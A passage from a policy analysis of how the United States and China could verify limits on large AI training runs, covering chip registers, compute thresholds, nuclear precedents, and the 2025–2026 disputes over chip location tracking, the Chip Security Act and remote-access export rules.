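Random sampling reduces how much of the record inspectors need to check. If an operator had falsified 1 per cent of its record, 300 random samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false piece. But the same model given the same question does not always produce exactly the same output, so inspectors need a way to tell ordinary variation from cheating.

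The inspectors would learn which model ran, when, on which chips, and whether the chips were training it or only running it. They would not see the model's weights, the training data or customers' messages, and they would learn nothing about chips without taps.

Many of the parts already exist. Some leading AI chips have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, would make the sealed room unnecessary. The system overview treats it as a fallback until the technique matures. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography "can already prove to an outside party that something happened" without exposing a model. That is true in principle, but Harack and colleagues found many open questions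 about the cost and difficulty of doing it across whole data centres. Baker and colleagues expect skilled cheats to get round these systems until engineers have made substantial progress.

### Infrastructure: counting and watching chips

Inspectors also have to account for the hardware, because a sealed room is useless for chips that nobody has declared. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the supply of advanced AI chips depends on TSMC, ASML and two or three makers of specialized memory. This makes the chips easier to account for than most digital technology.

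Each owner would declare where its chips are. Inspectors would match serial numbers to the list and track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Meters would record power use, heat and network traffic, which indicate how heavily the chips are being used. The total computation would have to match the jobs the operator declared.

Inspectors can also restrict what the hardware can do. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. If inspectors fit slow cables between the chips, a company can still run models for its customers but will struggle to train a large one. A new training method that requires less data exchange could make this restriction less effective.

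These checks show where the chips are, how many there are and roughly what they are doing, but not what a model can do. Large data centres are easy to count today, but Baker and colleagues list inferring a workload from its power use as an unsolved research problem.

Engineers could also build monitoring into the chips themselves. The buyer would then have to trust the designer, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chip show how hard it would be to win that trust. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer separate devices, which the two sides could build together using older manufacturing methods.

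### Three plans and their timetables

| Study | What it would verify | Main checks | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code where developers use thousands of chips for months | Six layers: chip features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Checks through people soon; no date for the technical layers |
| Harack and colleagues | Five kinds of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating computation in data centres | Commitments, checked in a neutral data centre | Pooled resources now; data-centre rules within a few years of serious effort |
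| Scher and colleagues | A ban on large training runs and on some AI research | Chip register, permanent monitoring, inspections at short notice | 120 days for the register; two to five years for robust monitoring built into chips |

Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months, while new chip features would take several years to reach a useful share of the world's hardware. Their estimate allows for some technical difficulties, since they assume that militaries will use AI, that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train across many sites. It is politically optimistic because it counts only the time after governments commit money and engineers. They expect only limited verification of AI weapons even after five years of work.

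Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They have written a complete draft treaty, with these main terms on verification:

- No developer may train a model with more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
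- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared building.
- Governments update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.
- If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.
- After a decision to inspect a suspected site, the host must open it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

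Under the draft treaty's severe terms, a Chinese inspector could stop a medium-sized training run at an American company, and an American inspector could do the same in China. But the draft is weak on suspected sites. Inspecting one requires the agreement of the treaty's whole executive council. The United States and China are the council's only initial members, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both governments would still have their spies, but a government with something to hide might accept the suspicion.

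### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose the two countries set a looser limit that bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a company breaks it. Each of the company's chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. OpenAI could have done this run in a month with a fifth of them.

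Inspectors could easily find a site with more than 100,000 such chips, because it is large, uses a great deal of power and has often been in the news. They would also need to know what the chips were doing. If the company said it was serving customers while it was training a model, heavy traffic between the chips would be suspicious, and the sealed-room check would fail because rerunning the declared work would not reproduce the record. But the monitoring devices must be in place before the training starts. A 29-day run can begin and end between two quarterly updates of a chip register, and an inspector who arrives in the sixth week may find the chips answering users' questions.

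The time available is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would be about 16 times its August 2024 level by December 2026. A site with 16 times the capacity of the one in this example would finish the run in under two days.

Splitting the run over smaller sites makes it harder to find. The last column of this table uses the judgements of Scher and colleagues.

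| Chips at each site | Time to do the whole run at one site | Sites needed to finish in 29 days | Finding a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 | Probably feasible |
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 100 | Unclear |
| 100 | About 79 years | 1,000 | May be quite difficult |

The table ignores the effects of distance between sites. The sites would have to exchange data constantly, which could slow the run and would create traffic that intelligence agencies could notice. More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of 100 sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be below 1 per cent. The risks are unlikely to be independent, though, because a method that conceals one site may conceal them all.

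A company could also split the run on paper by declaring ten runs of 10^25 operations, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. To prevent this, the rule has to count every operation in a model's history, and inspectors have to compare commitments for the weights at the start of each run with those from the end of earlier runs. Inspectors would still miss a new model trained on an old model's answers, since the two would share no weights.

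Undeclared chips are the hardest problem. A job that would take 10,000 chips in a hidden building 289 days would take 193 days if the company also diverted 5,000 chips' worth of work from a declared site. It could do this without raising an alarm if the declared site had 100,000 chips and its meters were accurate only to within 5 per cent. Inspectors could not solve this by watching only the best-known companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

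### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level falls threefold each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. If either rate held, the run in the example would shrink like this:

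| Years after the rule | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Time on 1,000 chips | Operations needed, falling sixfold a year | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 8 years | 10^26 | About 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.6 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 322 days | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 107 days | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |

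After three years at the faster rate, a developer could match the banned model in about two weeks of training, on a cluster that inspectors might not be able to find. The run would also fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. These average rates may not hold, but progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

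New models do not always need more compute than old ones. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier growth pattern, GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations of pretraining, the first stage of training. Instead it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates that Transformer reported. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A ban on pretraining runs larger than GPT-4.5's would not have stopped GPT-5.

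As developers acquire more chips, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. But raising a threshold exempts more capable models, while lowering it to keep covering the same abilities brings in many more developers and much smaller sites.

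Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* also uses compute as a proxy, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to check it directly. Inspectors can at least compare an operation count with the chips and time available.

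The draft treaty would ban research that would produce better algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to follow. But this ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because coming up with a good idea doesn't require a building or electricity. It would also restrict scientists' freedom, and Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea".

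### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Under the 1991 START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years to check missiles and bombers. An earlier treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors wait outside a former missile factory, weigh the trucks that came out and X-ray some of them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most have been destroyed.

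Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. They are scarce, expensive and physical, so inspectors can count them, seal them and track them from the factory. A limit on computing operations also resembles the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

Compliance is harder to verify for AI models than for missiles. Someone can copy a trained model in minutes and carry it out on a drive without any sensor detecting it. Cutting a missile in half destroys it permanently, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors cannot show that no copy survives elsewhere. Chips, unlike missiles, can also switch between permitted and forbidden work within a day. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

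Despite these differences, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification (2023)*, an earlier study by Mauricio Baker, concluded that with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation included developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware and setting up a partial system that governments could quickly extend in a crisis. Most of that work remains to be done. Nuclear negotiators also had decades to improve their methods, and they sometimes banned only what they could detect, which is why the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. An AI agreement could likewise begin with very large data centres, though the table of shrinking runs suggests that this would work for only a few years.

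### Why governments resist, and how proponents answer

Trade secrets are the most immediate worry. An inspector who reads training code learns how to build a competitor's model, and the US government already accuses Chinese companies of copying American ones. Proponents say the proof-based methods would address this. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how one country could run an agreed test on its own private data and show the other only a result that it can trust. This would protect trade secrets if the equipment worked as designed. But the network taps would handle some of the most valuable data in the world, so each government would have to be sure that the other was not using them to spy.

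Military secrets are harder to protect. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also use large computers, and may refuse to admit any foreigner. Scher and colleagues would let such sites rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer visitors. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive bases, or checking portable ones before the military moves them to secret locations. These concessions might make a treaty acceptable, but they would weaken checks where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

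Proponents of inspections can cite precedents to answer concerns about sovereignty. The IAEA already carries out inspections in China, working alongside Chinese agencies. Private companies also accept permanent inspectors from their own governments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two in every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. However, accepting foreign inspectors, such as Chinese officials in a Californian data centre, would be much harder than accepting domestic ones.

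An agreement would also demand more of the United States, which has most of the world's largest AI supercomputers. It would have to open more sites to inspection and would give up more by stopping development. Scher and colleagues admit that the country would lose its lead under their treaty. Many in Beijing fear instead that China would be held back. The Korea Times reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

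Baker and colleagues suggest a bargain. The United States restricts chip exports partly because it cannot see how buyers use the chips. If it could verify their use, it could replace some blanket bans with conditions, and American companies could sell more. China would get chips in return for accepting the checks. This seems more promising than appealing to shared danger, but the American government would have to trust a system that does not exist yet, and China would have to rely on a supply of chips that the United States could cut off again.

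### What officials have said about inspection

Nearly all of these proposals come from scholars. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly offered to let the other inspect its labs or data centres, or asked to inspect the other's.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked about exchanging testing methods and notifying the other country of incidents. Both measures would rely on what each government chose to disclose. Donald Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" seems to rule out an international inspectorate, though perhaps not a bilateral arrangement. Foreign governments would not see the audits that AI companies accepted in the White House accord.

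Xi Jinping has called for technical monitoring to keep AI under human control, apparently with each country doing its own monitoring at home. In July he also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", a statement Chinese negotiators could use to argue against a one-sided inspection scheme. Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times. It has not said publicly whether it would accept checks that applied equally to both countries.

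The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to develop verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, prefers "AI safety in parallel", which needs no inspections and is much closer to what Bessent has described. The two governments could still use such exchanges to try out a shared test or a jointly built network tap on an unimportant model, without first agreeing to any limits.

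## Chip tracking: the dispute over location checks and suspected backdoors

Locating declared chips should be one of the easier parts of verifying an AI agreement, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has software that does it. But American politicians proposed location checks to keep chips out of China, and China's internet regulator responded by questioning Nvidia about backdoors, which are hidden ways to bypass a device's security. The two governments have since moved further from any shared use of location checks.

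### How a chip can show roughly where it is

The method works because no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. A matching public key lets others check the signature.
2. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
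5. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the signal takes one millisecond each way, the sum is:

0.001 s × 200,000 km/s = 200 km

The chip is therefore within about 200 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because cables bend and the equipment along the way takes time to respond. If these delays add a millisecond to the round trip, a chip in the next room could appear up to 100 kilometres away. Measuring from servers in several cities narrows the area, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

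A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but not speed it up. If a smuggler moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its answer to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds. Relaying the messages through a computer in Malaysia would not help, because the computer would still have to wait for the chip's answer. If the smuggler had extracted the chip's secret key, however, the Malaysian computer could answer by itself.

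A slow response may only mean that the network is busy. The method is also too coarse near some borders. A one-millisecond delay to a server in Hanoi would not rule out a chip in China, which is less than 200 kilometres away. An unplugged chip does not respond at all, which is suspicious but does not show where it is.

The method also can't show what the chip is computing, or for whom. A chip in Malaysia would send the same response whether it was forecasting the weather for a local university or training a model for a company in Beijing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) pointed out that a company can use chips abroad without importing any components.

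### An American bill and a Chinese summons

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. They said the technology for it already existed, but Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that the company sold in China. The regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In the English version of the notice published by GMTEight, the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and locating" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.

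Neither point is evidence that the H20 contained such technology. But the regulator had some reason to ask, because buyers must largely trust a chip's design. The US government had also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Those trackers were not backdoors in the chips themselves, but they were unlikely to reassure a suspicious buyer.

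Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a backdoor would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The company did accept monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

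By that standard, Nvidia could have accepted an open location check, which cannot switch a chip off. But its denial could not settle the matter for Beijing, because Nvidia was the company accused of hiding a backdoor.

Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged local companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Trump administration had recently reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China. Beijing may have had motives besides security, because Chinese chipmakers stood to gain from Nvidia's lost sales.

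### The Chip Security Act since 2025

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By then its sponsors had made it much weaker. The table compares the two versions, based on Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of the act becoming law | Within one year |
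| Rules for reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Official assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of those stronger mechanisms | Commerce Department must require suitable ones | Commerce Department may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose from several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", and does not require any chip to respond to a server. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objected that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at short notice for this reason.

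The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

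Nvidia's own product supports Foster's account. In 2025 the company introduced optional software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that shows customers where their chips are. The software cannot switch the chips off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software partly uses communication delays to determine whether a chip is at an authorised site.

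On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. By then it was under heavy pressure from Washington. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, and had returned 11 days later. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under American investigation for smuggling chips to China. It denies diverting chips.

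The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI alone was estimated to have about five times that many at the start of 2025. Customers install the software on their own servers, so a smuggler can leave it off. It is still useful for honest customers who need to prove that their chips have not moved. Nvidia defended such tools in 2025 as optional and under the user's control, but for these customers the software is no longer optional.

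The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chip bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

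### The rule of 16 November 2026

One of the main ways Chinese companies used advanced American chips was to rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres when they could not buy their own. Even perfect tracking would have missed this, because the chips were where their owners said they were.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms:

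- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power.
- The limit also applies across data centres that share work, and to chips already installed if their use changes.
- Suppliers should keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign.
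- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a customer renting that many could do a modest training run of 10^24 operations in 39 days, but a very large run of 10^26 would take more than ten years.

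Enforcement depends on paperwork about customers, so a Chinese company could evade the rule by using a front company. The rule's legal footing is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export regulations. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence package, includes provisions on remote access.

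Beijing responded the next day. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the United States was applying its law to other countries' business, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

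China has acted on such threats before. When the United States extended its export restrictions in October 2025, China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, though both sides later shelved their measures, according to CNA. This time China seemed to want to avoid a confrontation, at least during Trump's visit to Shenzhen that week.

### Enforcement and containment

American supporters of tracking argue that export controls are of little use if smugglers can evade them. On this view, tracking imposes no new restriction on China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. A House committee had also concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to build its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Senator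 Elizabeth Warren wants "any chip that leaves the United States" to carry a tag.

Efforts to stop chip smuggling also burden law-abiding buyers, however. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that he supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

Beijing has two complaints, which need different answers. One is that a chip that reports to an American company is a security risk. This complaint is weak against the basic location check, in which the chip returns a signed random number that reveals nothing about the user's work. It is stronger against Nvidia's software, which also records power use and temperature and could show how hard the chips are working. Opening that software's code and collecting less data would help.

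Beijing would still complain of containment even if the chips were completely transparent. Chen Hong of East China Normal University called American policy "technological containment" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Washington calls largely the same policy enforcement, but American officials have done little to refute the charge of containment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

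### What a reciprocal version would need

An agreement limiting large training runs would need a register of chips, which Scher and colleagues propose updating every 90 days. Between updates, location checks could confirm daily that registered chips had not moved, but they would not find undeclared chips.

The checks would have to apply equally to both countries. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, not those in American data centres. A reciprocal scheme would cover chips in both Arizona and Guizhou, including Chinese designs as well as Nvidia's. Each country would also have to host the other's servers. Beijing is too far from Arizona for response times measured there to show which American state a chip is in, so Chinese inspectors would need a sealed server near the American site.

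Joint design matters most for the secret keys. If Nvidia issued them and kept copies, the US government might compel it to fake answers for chips that had moved. China could do the same with a Chinese manufacturer. The two sides would therefore need to create keys that neither could copy, and both would need to receive the answers directly. Publishing the code of Nvidia's current software does not solve this, because the software sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs.

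Open inspection of hardware is harder. Inspectors could take apart chips picked at random from a delivery, but those chips would no longer be usable, and the sample might miss a few that differ from the rest. The separate monitoring devices that Harack and colleagues prefer would be easier to examine, but each would prove only its own location, so inspectors would have to seal it to the server to prevent anyone from removing the chips and leaving the device behind.

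Both governments would also have to agree on what happens to the data. A map of a country's AI chips would be useful to military planners, and China would not want to supply evidence for the next round of export restrictions. Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act should require the Commerce Department to record every exported chip's location and user, partly because the record could later help verify a treaty. The record could serve that purpose, but it would be a poor start to a joint scheme if the United States had collected it alone to enforce its own controls.

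China would want something in return, and Baker and colleagues had suggested access to chips. But Washington is moving toward restricting that access. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200 there, even though it is licensed. If American chips remain unavailable to China, its government has little to gain from helping to track them.
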